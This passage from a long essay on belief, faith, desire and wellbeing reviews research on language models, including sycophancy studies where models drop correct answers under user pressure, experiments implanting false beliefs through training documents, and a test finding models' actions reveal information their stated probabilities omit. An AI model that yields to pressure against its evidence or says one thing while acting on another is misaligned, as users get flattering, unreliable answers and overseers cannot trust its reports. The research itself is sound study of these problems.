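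Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, found that the results depend on how much a model may write before it answers again. He gave small open models multiple-choice questions, told them that he didn't think their answer was right, and asked if they were sure. When the models could write up to 1,024 tokens, they abandoned between 3.6% and 19.7% of their right answers and corrected between 33.7% and 49.6% of their wrong ones, depending on the model and the questions. Lee calculates the overall change in accuracy as:

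change = (1 − a)c − ak

where *a* is the share of questions the model got right at first, *c* the share of wrong answers it corrects and *k* the share of right answers it abandons. For one model, Qwen3-4B, these were 0.66, 0.432 and 0.136, so being challenged raised its accuracy by 5.7 points. With only 96 tokens, the same model corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers, and its accuracy fell slightly.

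A model that changes its answer after "Are you sure?" may therefore be reconsidering, as a careful doctor would, but not all the changes look like that. Even with room to write, Qwen3-4B gave up 11.3% of the right answers to which it had assigned at least 90% probability, although the user had offered no reason. These were small models, so the figures may not hold for the ones most people use.

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested four recent commercial models by adding a claim that supported a particular answer to each question and varying who made it. On a mixed set, where half of the claims were right and half wrong, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's answer 78% of the time and Claude Opus 5 21%. Opus 5 deferred to users much less, but it also adopted few answers from more credible sources, such as an expert or a textbook. It adopted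 those answers only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5, even though the source was correcting a mistake in half of the cases. Instructions not to defer to users also made models less willing to learn from good sources.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that the models they tested are sycophantic because they treat a user's statement as evidence and give it too much weight. To test the common explanation that sycophancy is a wish to please, they told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. This made little difference. The models also followed a source more often when told it had been right more often in the past, and they tended to side with a credible source when the user disagreed with it. The conclusion seems right for factual questions with a fixed set of answers, though a model might still flatter a user who shows it a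 poem.

Models give an expert more weight than a stranger in conversation, but when Slocum and colleagues implanted beliefs through training, the apparent authority of the documents made little difference. So a model may weigh its sources sensibly when it answers a question and still hold a background belief that it took from a document marked as false. Of the models tested here, Opus 5 came closest to ignoring evidence altogether, but it changed its answer in about a quarter of the cases and may have had good reasons for keeping some of its other answers.

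### What faith would take

Blind faith is easier for a machine to have than faith like Sydney's in her brother, because it requires only a belief, or a belief-like state, that has the wrong relation to evidence. The experiments with false documents come fairly close to producing such a state.

For one thing, she cares whether he stays sober. Nobody would say she has faith that he will start drinking again, even if she thought it likely and planned around it. Nothing in the experiments suggests that the cake model wanted cakes to need 450°F. A system can be more certain than its evidence allows without caring about anything. *Trans-Belief* (Dagan, 2024) proposes an AI system with processes resembling religious belief, which nobody appears to have tested. In Dagan's outline, the system collects support for a belief and treats it as simply true once the support passes a threshold, for which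 he suggests values such as 0.51 or 0.7. This rounds 0.7 up to 1, much as a thermostat turns a temperature into "on". Dagan himself describes belief in God as trust in someone, which the threshold leaves out.

Faith also involves risk. Sydney may lose her savings if she is wrong about the café, and her brother may steal from the flat. In a partly relevant experiment, Slocum and colleagues put models into imagined situations where acting on the false claim would do real harm. Models that were only pretending to accept the claim often dropped it, while models that had learned it from documents were more likely to act on it. This is good evidence that the trained models weren't pretending. But the harm would have fallen on other people, as it did in the shipowner's case. To take a risk of its own, a model would need something to lose, such as a goal that matters to it, so the requirement of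 risk depends on the one about caring.

The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trusting someone from merely relying on them. Immanuel Kant's neighbours are said to have set their clocks by his daily walk. If he had slept in, he would have inconvenienced them but not betrayed them. Sydney's brother would betray her if he sold her television. When a model gives an expert more weight than a stranger, it relies on the expert in roughly the way the neighbours relied on Kant. In most conversations it also has no history with the user on which to build the kind of trust H. H. Price meant by believing *in* someone. An agent that keeps notes about one person for years would have such a history, but it would still be unclear whether a broken promise could be more to it than a failed prediction.

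The last requirement in Howard-Snyder's account of faith, staying committed while in doubt, may be the easiest to test. So far, researchers have mostly found commitment or doubt, but not both together. The models with implanted beliefs stood firm, but their internal states mostly represented the claims as true, so there was little sign of doubt to overcome. Models that yield to a user's objection may have doubts, but they don't stay committed.

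An agent that keeps trying to repair a program after its tests have failed ten times looks a little more like this, but it might be following an instruction to continue, or it might not know that its chances are poor. To tell these apart, researchers could give an agent a long project that depends on a colleague keeping a promise, and let the news about the colleague get gradually worse. They could ask the agent how likely he is to deliver, compare its answer with its internal states, and watch whether it keeps planning around him. If it kept relying on him without being told to while its estimate fell to a half, but stopped once he had plainly broken his word, it would be behaving as Sydney does when she gives her brother the key. If it kept relying on him even then, it would be behaving like the father who won't watch the video.

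## How belief combines with desire to produce action

On the Humean theory of motivation, every action needs both a belief about how things are and a desire that sets the aim. For example, Sydney gives her brother a key to her flat partly because she thinks he might stay sober. A neighbour could think his chances just as good and do nothing, because she doesn't care what happens to him. The theory is named after David Hume, who wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He meant that reasoning can show people how to get what they want but can't make them want it.

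### Two lists and a taxi

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe gave the best-known illustration of direction of fit in *Intention* (1957). She imagined a man shopping with a list from his wife while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may contain the same words, but they serve different purposes. If the man buys margarine and the detective has written "butter", the detective should correct his list. If the wife's list says "butter", the man can't fix his mistake by changing it to "margarine". The detective's list works like a belief and the wife's like a desire.

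Michael Smith restated this difference in 1987 in terms of what beliefs and desires tend to do. When Sydney sees that the fridge is empty, her belief that there is beer in it tends to disappear, while her desire for a beer tends to remain and lead her to the shop. Smith argued that anyone who acts for a reason has a goal, and that having a goal means having a desire, because it is a state that the world has to change to fit.

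The same belief can therefore lead two people to act differently. Suppose Sydney and her flatmate both think there is a 10% chance that the bus will make them miss their train. Sydney has a job interview and would pay $100 not to miss it. Her flatmate is going shopping and would pay $5. A taxi would certainly get them there on time but costs $8 more than the bus. Their expected losses from taking the bus are:

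Sydney: 0.1 × $100 = $10

flatmate: 0.1 × $5 = $0.50

Sydney should take the taxi and her flatmate the bus, although they agree about the traffic.

Working backwards from an action to a belief is harder. Sydney would also take the taxi if she thought the bus had a 50% chance of being late and valued catching the train at only $20. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), by the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, quotes Robert Stalnaker's definitions of desire and belief, which raise the same difficulty because neither can be applied without the other. He held that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it, along with one's other beliefs, were true.

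Wilder points out that an observer can explain any behaviour by ascribing strange enough beliefs and preferences. The observer therefore has to assume that the person is at least roughly rational, and to look at many of that person's choices. The statistician Leonard Savage proved that someone whose preferences are coherent enough must act as if she were combining definite probabilities with definite values.

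### Whether a belief about what is good can motivate by itself

Suppose Sydney hates hospitals but visits her grandmother in one because she believes she ought to. A Humean would say she must also want to do what she ought, or want her grandmother to be less lonely. Thomas Nagel agreed in 1970 that we can always ascribe a desire like this, but he denied that it has to explain the visit. We may ascribe it only because Sydney went, and her belief may have produced both the desire and the action. John McDowell argued similarly that when a kind person sees that somebody is in trouble, her way of seeing the situation is enough to move her to help, without a separate desire to do so.

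Humeans reply that people can see what is good and be unmoved by it. In 1979 Michael Stocker described a politician who once cared deeply about other people's suffering. Years later he still thinks it would be good to help them, but he no longer wants to. Someone with severe depression may likewise keep all her beliefs about what is worth doing but have no motivation to act on them. If the motivation has gone and the belief hasn't changed, the belief can't have been sufficient for the motivation.

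McDowell could answer that such people no longer see the situation as they used to. This is possible, but if everyone who is unmoved counts as not really seeing the situation, no case could count against his view. A better answer is that a belief about what is good moves people insofar as they are rational, and that depression interferes with this. Smith himself holds a similar view, that someone who judges that she ought to act but has no desire to do so is irrational by her own standards.

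A depressed person can believe that something is good and still not pursue it, so such a belief isn't always enough for action. But it may sometimes create a desire that leads to action. That possibility makes Hume's claim that reasoning can never give people a new aim harder to defend than the claim that people need some desire when they act.

### Beliefs about one's own ability

The bus example held the belief fixed and varied the desire. To vary the belief instead, suppose a student values a better grade at 10 and rates the effort of a month's revision at 4. If she thinks revising has a 20% chance of getting her the grade, it is worth 2 − 4 = −2 to her, and she has no reason to start. If she thinks the chance is 60%, it is worth 6 − 4 = 2, and she has a reason to start even though she wants the grade no more than before.

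In 1977 the psychologist Albert Bandura introduced the term self-efficacy for a person's belief that she can carry out a particular course of action. It differs from believing that the action would work. A smoker may be certain that quitting would improve her health but doubt that she can quit. Bandura thought that self-efficacy affects whether people attempt something, how hard they try and how long they persist.

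People with high self-efficacy tend to try harder, but past success could explain both the confidence and the effort. Weinberg, Gould and Jackson therefore manipulated people's confidence in a 1979 experiment. Each student tried to hold a leg out longer than an opponent who was secretly working with the researchers. Some students heard that the opponent had a knee injury, others that he was a university athlete. The researchers arranged for every student to lose. Those who thought their opponent was injured held out longer, even in a second round after losing the first.

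Confidence can also make people careless. In 2002 Vancouver and colleagues had students play Mastermind, a code-breaking game, and found that players tended to perform worse after their self-efficacy rose. The overconfident players made more logical errors. This fits the belief–desire account as well as Bandura's result does, since a student who is sure one evening's revision is enough has no reason to do a month of it.

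Schools have tried to use such beliefs on a large scale. Carol Dweck calls the belief that people can develop their intelligence a growth mindset. Yeager and colleagues (2019) tested an online lesson about it on more than 12,000 ninth-graders, mostly 14 or 15 years old, in 65 American public schools. The lesson took less than an hour. Students in the comparison group learned about the brain but not about whether intelligence can change. Among lower-achieving students, the lesson raised average grades by 0.10 points on a scale that runs to about 4, and it reduced the share with a D or F average by about five percentage points. It worked better in schools where other students tended to take on difficult tasks.

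In 2023 Macnamara and Burgoyne combined 63 studies of growth-mindset programmes, covering nearly 98,000 students. The average effect on achievement was 0.05 standard deviations, which was no longer statistically significant once they corrected for the tendency of journals to publish positive results. In the best-designed studies it was 0.02. They also found that researchers with a financial interest in the programmes reported larger effects. Defenders answer that an average over all students hides the benefit to struggling students, and another meta-analysis published that year did find larger effects in the groups that researchers expected to benefit.

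The 2019 trial remains good evidence of a small effect on lower-achieving students, because it was large, randomised and planned in advance. It doesn't support the idea that changing a belief transforms how people do at school. Believing that effort improves grades gives a student a reason to work only if she wants better grades, and it helps her only if effort does improve grades at her school.

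### What could play the part of desire in an AI system

Frankish (2024) points out in *What are large language models doing?* that if a person wrote a chatbot's replies, we would assume that she wanted to give a cooperative reply and believed that her words expressed one. A chatbot's equivalent of desire might be the reward its developers used in training, its instructions, or a goal it learned.

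Reward is the least convincing candidate for what an AI system desires. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes reinforcement learning as an agent with desires and a little demon that manipulates them. On this view, reward changes what the system wants, but the system need not want reward. Similarly, evolution favoured people who had children, but someone who wants a beer isn't trying to have descendants.

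Training by reward may still matter to whether a system acts at all. Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that reinforcement learning produces agents, whereas supervised learning, which trains a system to match given answers, does not. Both kinds of system learn to respond differently to different inputs, but only reinforcement learning adjusts a system according to whether its outputs help achieve some further result.

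Instructions look more like desires than beliefs. If a grocery agent's instructions say to keep six bottles of beer in the fridge, that aim combines with its information about the stock to produce an order. In an experiment by Park and colleagues, software ran 25 characters in a simulated town called Smallville, and each request to the language model included the character's goals and relevant memories. One character, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited others, collected suggestions and coordinated the event.

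Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that, on almost every leading theory, language agents can have beliefs and desires. Butlin disagreed in a 2024 paper. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of course slides from Sorbonne Université, compares the two views. Butlin accepts that the Smallville characters are agents and represent their goals, but he denies that representing a goal is enough for desiring it. He uses Warren Quinn's example of Radioman, who is in a state that makes him turn on any radio he comes across, even though he doesn't want to hear anything and sees no value in what he is doing.

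Butlin adds two conditions. The system must choose its actions by practical reasoning, a process that counts as successful when it chooses actions that serve the system's goals. It must also have acquired its desires in a way that tends to make them fit together, as when people drop an ambition that keeps frustrating their other plans. The Smallville characters fail the second condition because their designers fixed their goals and the characters reflect only on their memories. Whether they meet the first depends on what the underlying model learned in training.

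The second condition may be too strict, because a newborn wants milk without ever having revised its desires to make them consistent. Radioman's state is enough to explain why he turns on radios, even if it gives him no reason to do so. Someone who wants to predict what a shopping agent will order can treat its instructions as its desires. Butlin's conditions matter more for deciding whether the agent would be worse off if its order never arrived.

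A model might also have goals that no user gave it. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman look for these in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). They start from interpretationism, which Lederman and Mahowald had also applied to language models in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024). According to Beckmann and Butlin, Goldstein and Lederman aim to find something whose behaviour one can predict by ascribing to it a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires. Like Chalmers, they rule out the model as a whole.

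Suppose a chatbot explains how to unblock a sink but refuses to explain how to poison a neighbour. If we assume that it wants to do whatever the user asks, we can predict only the first reply. Assuming that it wants to help without causing serious harm lets us predict both, and also make predictions about requests nobody has tried. There is some evidence of such stable preferences. Daily Nous (2025), a news site for philosophers, quotes Anthropic's report that Claude consistently avoided activities that could contribute to real-world harm and preferred creative, helpful and philosophical ones. Anthropic was assessing its own model, though Eleos AI carried out part of the work. Training probably produced these preferences, but that alone doesn't make them less real, since many human preferences come from upbringing.

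Perhaps the best evidence that a system has learned a goal is that it keeps pursuing the goal when something gets in the way. *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* uses "wanting" to mean this behaviour and makes no claim about inner feelings. A blender doesn't want to blend apples, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might reasonably start to talk about its goals.

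*Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* also claims that being good at long tasks and wanting things are more or less the same fact. A reply objects that a system could be very good at answering "Which action would maximise X?" without wanting X. It might answer equally well if asked about Y next, in which case the desire comes from the person asking. A coding agent that works around a failed test is pursuing the user's goal with some persistence, which is part of what Goldstein and Levinstein mean by robust dispositions to act. To show that the goal was its own, the agent would have to keep pursuing it when given unrelated instructions.

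### Testing stated beliefs against actions

Since an action depends on both belief and desire, one might think that nobody could test a model's stated beliefs against its actions without first knowing what it wants. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, found a way round this. Suppose a model gives two patients, Ana and Ben, the same 30% chance of heart disease, and then diagnoses Ana with it and clears Ben. If 30% is what it really believes about both, it has no reason to treat them differently, whatever it thinks of false alarms and missed cases. The difference must be random, like the result of a coin toss, and so it should tell us nothing about who is ill:

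P(ill | stated probability, action) = P(ill | stated probability)

One pair of patients can't show whether the model's stated probabilities are sincere, because chance could explain why only Ana is ill. But suppose the model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of being ill, then diagnoses 40 of them and clears 60. If the stated probabilities are sincere, about 30% of each group should be ill, which is 12 of the 40 and 18 of the 60. If instead 24 of the 40 and only 6 of the 60 are ill, the model's diagnoses reflected information that its stated probabilities left out. A calibration check would miss this, because 30 of the 100 patients are ill in both cases.

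Yamin and colleagues tried the test on four medical tasks, with 200 cases in each. Two used real records of heart disease and diabetes, and two used simulated children with a fever or persistent crying. The models gave a probability in one conversation and made a decision in another, where they could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The researchers measured how much better they could predict who was ill when they knew the model's action as well as its stated probability. The table shows the percentage by which knowing the action reduced their prediction error. If a model's report of its belief was sincere and complete, the reduction should be about zero.

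| Model | Heart disease | Crying | Fever | Diabetes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.4 | 6.3 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9.9 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22.4 | −3.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 5.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.6 | 11.1 | 5.0 | 30.1 | 15.2 |

A separate statistical test found that every model's actions on every task contained some information missing from its stated probabilities. The amount was usually small for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, except on heart disease, but considerable for Llama. The averages for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and for DeepSeek R1 are uncertain, and the true values could be zero.

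A model that stated random numbers and acted at random would pass this test. Yamin and colleagues therefore also checked whether beliefs guided actions. If they did, the model's choices should shift towards those that make sense for an ill patient as its stated probability of illness rises. The choices clearly shifted this way in 9 of the 16 combinations of model and task. In 6 others the results were consistent with such a shift but inconclusive, and Llama's choices about fever went against it.

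The researchers describe a failure as a sign that a model knows more than it says. That may be so, but rounding would have a similar effect if a model said "30%" for patients whose risk it privately estimated at 27% and 33%. The test also assumes that a model's values depend only on the decision and on whether the patient is ill. A model might diagnose older patients more readily because it thinks a missed case is worse for them. If age also predicts heart disease better than the model realises, its decisions would add information about who is ill, even though its stated probabilities were sincere. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish such a preference from a belief by observing behaviour, and choose to count it as belief.

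Passing the test would show only that a model behaves like some roughly rational agent with the stated belief, and a clever enough deceiver could behave that way too. The results still support using the strongest models' stated probabilities to explain their medical decisions, if someone has checked them on that task.

### Training a model to act on what it believes

In that experiment the models' values were unknown. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, supplied them instead. In one of their cases, a 27-year-old student has failed all her courses, and a model has to decide whether to step in with academic support. Unnecessary support costs 100, and failing to help a student who then drops out costs 1,000. If *p* is the model's credence that she will drop out, stepping in has an expected cost of (1 − p) × 100 and holding back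 one of p × 1,000. These are equal at:

p* = 100 / (100 + 1,000) ≈ 0.09

The model should step in when its credence is above this threshold. If the two harms were swapped, the threshold would be 0.91. A model with a credence of 0.5 should therefore help the student in the first case and hold back in the second, even though its belief about her is the same.

The researchers tested six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families on cases from 20 fields. They first asked for a probability without mentioning costs, then added the costs and asked for the probability again, along with a decision. When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated. Adding the costs also shifted their probabilities by an average of 16 to 24 percentage points, after allowing for random variation. Clifford's shipowner made a similar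 mistake when he let the price of repairs affect his opinion of the ship.

The models were then trained on examples that combined their own original probability with the action that follows from it. This reduced both errors, including in fields the models hadn't trained on. The trained models had more trouble when the costs came in an unfamiliar form, such as a bet instead of an insurance premium. When training left out whole classes of cost descriptions, models that answered directly still chose wrongly in 16 to 43% of cases. Writing out the calculation helped a great deal. The three strongest models needed training less, because without it they chose wrongly only 5 to 8% of the time when they reasoned step by step.

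This is good evidence that developers can teach small models to combine a belief with an aim. But the prompts stated the consequences of each mistake, so the results aren't evidence about what the models want, and a model could step in to help the student without caring whether she graduates.

### Belief without desire

In another version of the task, the researchers replaced one or both of the costs with an irrelevant sentence of the same length, such as a remark that the support would take about 45 minutes. The model could still estimate the student's chance of dropping out but had no threshold to compare it with, so the right response was to give the probability and decline to decide. When answering directly, the untrained models correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in only 11 to 43% of cases. Training raised this to between 85% and 99.7%.

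On Hume's view, a belief leads to action only when combined with a desire. A model that puts a student's chance of dropping out at 0.5 has no reason to recommend or withhold support unless it treats one mistake as worse than the other. If it recommends support anyway, it must be relying on some other aim or habit, such as a general tendency to offer help. An opponent of Hume could reply that the model needs only a further belief, that dropping out would be bad for the student. But that belief leads to action only in a system that already responds to what is good, and a politician who has stopped caring could hold it too.

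Even without desire, belief can lead to further beliefs, as when Sydney concludes from the empty fridge that her flatmate drank the last bottle. Similarly, when a language model internally marks a sentence as true, this can change what the model concludes next. But the marking affects the answer on the screen only because training has also given the model a tendency to answer questions. Stalnaker would count that tendency as a desire, since he thinks a disposition to bring something about is enough. Butlin's answer would depend on how the model acquired the tendency and whether it fits with anything else the model is trying to do.

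## How beliefs affect how happy people are

Suppose Sydney took the taxi, reached her job interview on time and now has to wait a week for a decision she can no longer affect. She will still probably have a better week if she believes she got the job than if she believes she didn't, and her belief will also affect how she feels when she hears the answer.

### What researchers measure

If a researcher asks Sydney that week whether she is happy, her answer will depend on how the question is worded. "How happy are you at this moment?" measures momentary feeling. Researchers often ask it several times a day on people's phones, a method called experience sampling, so that people don't have to recall past feelings. "Taken all together, how happy are you with your life these days?" measures life satisfaction, which is a person's judgement of their life as a whole. *A computational and neural model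 of momentary subjective well-being* (Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues, 2014) used both questions. The psychologist Ed Diener's life satisfaction scale adds up people's ratings, from 1 to 7, of how far they agree with five statements, such as "In most ways my life is close to my ideal".

Meaning is the feeling that one's life makes sense and is worth something. In official British surveys, people rate how worthwhile they find the things they do, from 0 to 10. A nurse at the end of a bad night shift might feel miserable but be fairly satisfied with her life and think her work extremely worthwhile.

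Wellbeing is how well a life goes for the person living it. No questionnaire measures it directly, because people disagree about what it consists of. If only pleasant experience matters, asking people often enough how they feel at that moment would come close to measuring it. But if friendship or knowledge is good for people whether or not they enjoy it, someone could give the top answer to every question and still lack things that would make their life better.

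Researchers label types of happiness differently. *Between Pleasure and Contentment* uses "eudaimonic" for questions about being happy with life in general, while many psychologists reserve it for meaning or living well. The questions in a study are therefore a safer guide to what it measured than its labels.

### Hope before and after the result

Rutledge and colleagues studied how small wins and losses combine to affect mood. They gave 26 people £20 each and had them play 150 rounds of a game. In each round, players chose between a guaranteed amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely results. Every two or three rounds, they moved a slider to show how happy they were, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 100. Players finished with £28.51 on average but were no happier than when they started. During the game, their ratings typically changed by about 17 points from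 one to the next, although the largest prize was only £3.

The researchers explained these movements with the following model:

happiness after round t = w₀ + w₁ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ CRⱼ + w₂ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ EVⱼ + w₃ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ RPEⱼ

Each sum runs over all the rounds so far, from j = 1 to j = t. The terms are:

- CR, the certain reward, is the amount the player received if she took the safe option.
- EV, the expected value, is the average payout of the gamble if she chose to gamble. A gamble between £2 and nothing has an expected value of £1.
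- RPE, the reward prediction error, is what the gamble paid minus its expected value. Winning £2 in that gamble gives +£1, and winning nothing gives −£1.
- w₀ is the player's baseline mood, and the other weights are how strongly each kind of event affects her.
- γ, the forgetting factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes older rounds count for less. It averaged 0.61, so a win five rounds ago had about 8% of the effect of a win just now (0.61⁵ ≈ 0.08).

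In the model, a higher expected value (EV) raises mood when the player chooses the gamble but lowers it when the result arrives, because the reward prediction error (RPE) is the payout minus the expected value. RPE had a larger weight than EV, so high expectations lowered mood overall.

This has a consequence for people who are too hopeful. Suppose Sydney and her flatmate both gamble on £2 or nothing at even odds. The flatmate knows the odds and expects £1. Sydney feels lucky, thinks she has a 90% chance and expects £1.80. To keep the arithmetic simple, let w₀ be 50, w₂ be 4 and w₃ be 7, and ignore earlier rounds. After a win, Sydney's happiness is 50 + (4 × 1.8) + (7 × 0.2) = 58.6. The other values follow in the same way:

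| | Flatmate, who expects £1 | Sydney, who expects £1.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the result | 54 | 57.2 |
| After winning £2 | 61 | 58.6 |
| After winning nothing | 47 | 44.6 |

Sydney's mistake makes her 3.2 points happier while she waits. It makes her 2.4 points less happy afterwards whether she wins or loses, because a win hardly surprises her and a loss disappoints her badly.

There is good evidence for both halves of this effect. In one version of the game, the researchers hid the results of half the gambles and just added the money to the player's total. Players were still happier after choosing gambles with a higher expected value, so hope itself affected their happiness. Another 18,420 people played a shorter, unpaid version on their phones. When the researchers split these players into 92 groups, prediction errors outweighed expected values in all but one. Vanhasbroeck and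 colleagues repeated the study in 2021 with a plan they had registered in advance. They mostly confirmed the results, according to *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, a FORRT page that tracks replications. *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* (2026) reports the same pattern in several new data sets.

Players in the original game could see the true odds, so applying the model to Sydney's mistaken odds extends it beyond what the experiment tested. *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (Blain and Rutledge, 2020) gives some support for this extension. In that study, players had to learn the odds, and the size of a prize was unrelated to the chance of winning it. Their happiness depended on how surprising a win or loss was, given what they had learned so far, rather than on how far the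 prize exceeded the expected amount. This suggests that the 2014 model gives too much weight to money.

Rutledge and colleagues suggest that an airline could make use of low expectations by telling passengers there is a 50% chance of a six-hour delay and then announcing a one-hour delay. With the weights from Sydney's example and hours in place of pounds, passengers would expect to lose three hours but lose only one, for a total effect of 4 × (−3) + 7 × 2 = +2. They would end up slightly happier than before they heard about any delay, though the researchers point out that the airline might suffer in other ways.

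Whether being too hopeful is worth it depends on how long the hope and the disappointment last, which a game with a six-second wait can't show. If Sydney enjoys a hopeful week and gets over the bad news in a day, she may be happier overall. The University of Miami's *The highs and lows of expectation in the real world* (2020) reports on students' emotions about their exam grades, which they care about much more than £2. Their emotions depended more on how a grade compared with their expectations than on the grade itself, and the effects lasted for hours. In another study of exam results, Kate Sweeny and James Shepperd found that the harm from high hopes outweighed the benefits. But they asked students for their predictions just before revealing the grades, so the optimists had almost no time to enjoy their optimism.

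People also differ in how strongly results affect their mood. In *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood*, Carrillo, Benhamou and colleagues (2026) had 163 volunteers do mood tasks twice, two weeks apart. Each person's baseline mood and how much results affected it were reasonably stable, so the same false hope might lower one person's mood much more than another's.

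### Interpretation and cognitive therapy

When Sydney learns that she didn't get a job, she might think that the other candidate had ten years' experience, or that nobody will ever hire her. According to appraisal theories of emotion, which the psychologists Magda Arnold and Richard Lazarus developed, how she feels depends on whether she thinks the news matters to her goals, whom she holds responsible, and whether she believes she can cope with it. She will be angry if she thinks the panel cheated, but is more likely to be ashamed if she thinks she let herself down.

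In 1964 Speisman, Lazarus and colleagues tested this idea by showing people a film of a painful initiation rite with different soundtracks. Some viewers heard a narrator dwell on the pain, others heard that it didn't hurt much, and others heard a detached, scholarly commentary. The last two groups had weaker bodily signs of stress, even though the narrator who denied the pain was misleading viewers. Everyone saw the same pictures, so the difference came from how the narration led them to interpret the rite.

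Cognitive therapy applies this idea to depression. Aaron Beck, who developed it in the 1960s, proposed that depressed people have automatic thoughts, such as "nobody wants to see me", which they accept without checking. The therapist helps the patient write the thought down, say how strongly she believes it, list the evidence on both sides and look for a better explanation. The patient may then test the original thought, for instance by inviting three colleagues for coffee and comparing their answers with her prediction. The aim is a more accurate belief, so the therapist shouldn't tell her that she is popular if all three decline. Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) combines this work with changes in what the patient does.

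Cognitive behavior therapy (CBT) clearly helps with depression. Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive behavior therapy vs. control conditions, other psychotherapies, pharmacotherapies and combined treatment*, combined 409 trials with 52,702 patients. CBT reduced depression by about 0.79 standard deviations more than control conditions such as usual care or a waiting list. It worked about as well as medication in the short term and better in the longer term. Part of the measured benefit may depend on the control group, since the National Elf Service's *One therapy, many disorders* reports that a later review of CBT for several disorders found notably larger effects compared with waiting lists than with usual care.

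It is much less clear that CBT works by changing what patients believe. If it did, one would expect it to do better than therapies that leave patients' beliefs alone, but Cuijpers and colleagues found no clear advantage over other psychotherapies. *Comparative Efficacy of Seven Psychotherapeutic Interventions for Patients with Depression* (2013) had already found only small differences between CBT and treatments such as interpersonal therapy, which works on relationships, and behavioural activation, in which patients plan and carry out rewarding activities. The evidence for behavioural activation was less robust at the time, but in 2016 a British trial led by David Richards compared it with CBT in 440 adults, and patients did about as well with either.

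In 1996, Neil Jacobson and colleagues tested which parts of cognitive therapy make it work. They randomly assigned 150 depressed patients to behavioural activation alone, activation plus work on automatic thoughts, or the full therapy. All three groups improved by about the same amount. Disputing the patients' beliefs seemed to add nothing, which is a serious problem for Beck's explanation.

In Beck's defense, the patients who only changed their activities also came to think less negatively. Someone who goes for coffee with a colleague gets evidence that people want to see her. So changed beliefs might still be what relieves depression, with activity as one way of changing them. But in 1984 Anne Simons and colleagues found that patients on antidepressants also lost their negative beliefs, to about the same degree as patients in cognitive therapy. In those patients the change in belief looks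 more like a result of recovery than its cause. To separate the two, researchers would have to measure belief and mood often enough to see which changes first, and ideally change one without the other. The film experiment shows that an interpretation can alter a feeling for a few minutes, but not that changing a depressed person's beliefs is what makes her well.

### Whether flattering errors help

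According to *Adaptive value of positive illusions* (2025), Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown argued in 1988 that most mentally healthy people think too well of themselves, exaggerate their control over events and are unrealistically optimistic about the future. They called these errors positive illusions and thought the illusions helped to keep people well. Cognitive therapists, by contrast, try to replace false, gloomy beliefs with true ones, which seems to assume that healthy people see themselves accurately.

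Plenty of evidence shows that people rate themselves highly. *Seeing the self through rose-colored glasses* mentions that most respondents put themselves above average for intelligence, driving and charisma, and that people were willing to bet money on such judgements. Some of them must be wrong, but the ratings alone don't show which ones, since a woman who says she drives better than most may be an excellent driver. In 1994 Randall Colvin and Jack Block objected that much of the research never compared people's opinions of themselves with the facts.

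*The Illusion of Moral Superiority* tests separately whether people's high opinions of themselves are inaccurate and whether the inaccuracy makes them better off. Taylor and Brown's supporters need to show both. In the study, 270 people rated themselves and the average person on various traits. Nearly everyone overrated their own morality compared with other people's, and by more than they overrated their ability or sociability. But those who overrated their morality most did not have higher self-esteem, which is the benefit one would expect.

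Even when researchers know who is wrong about themselves, it is hard to tell whether the error helps. Suppose Ana and Ben both rate their intelligence at 8 out of 10, but on a test Ana scores 8 and Ben 5. If they are equally content, thinking well of oneself may be what makes people happy, and Ben's error may matter only because it raises his opinion of himself. In 2019, Sarah Humberg and colleagues compared the effects of high self-ratings and of overrating oneself, using tests of reasoning and vocabulary and data on more than 2,800 people. In most cases, how highly people rated themselves best predicted how well they were doing. Overrating oneself had a separate effect on only a few measures, and accurate self-knowledge had no general benefit.

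Michael Dufner and colleagues take a more favourable view of self-enhancement, the tendency to see oneself too positively. Their meta-analysis found that people who did this more were on average more satisfied with life and less depressed. *Self‐enhancement and physical health* gives the correlation between self-enhancement and psychological health as 0.18 when the results came from self-evaluations and 0.12 when they came from peers. Squaring these correlations shows that about 3% and 1.4% of the differences in psychological health go with differences in self-enhancement. Some of the link may come from people who describe everything cheerfully, including themselves and their lives. Dufner and colleagues also found that self-enhancement predicted later improvement, which makes it harder to dismiss the link as a side effect of being happy. But some of the studies measured self-enhancement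 by narcissism or by a tendency to give flattering answers, neither of which is the same as having a false belief.

De Meza and Dawson (2021), in *Neither an optimist nor a pessimist be*, had a better way of identifying mistakes. They used a British survey that followed 1,601 people for 18 years. Every year it asked them whether they expected to be better off, worse off or about the same financially a year later, and how their finances had in fact changed since the year before. Scoring the answers as +1, −1 and 0 gives:

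forecast error = average expectation − average result

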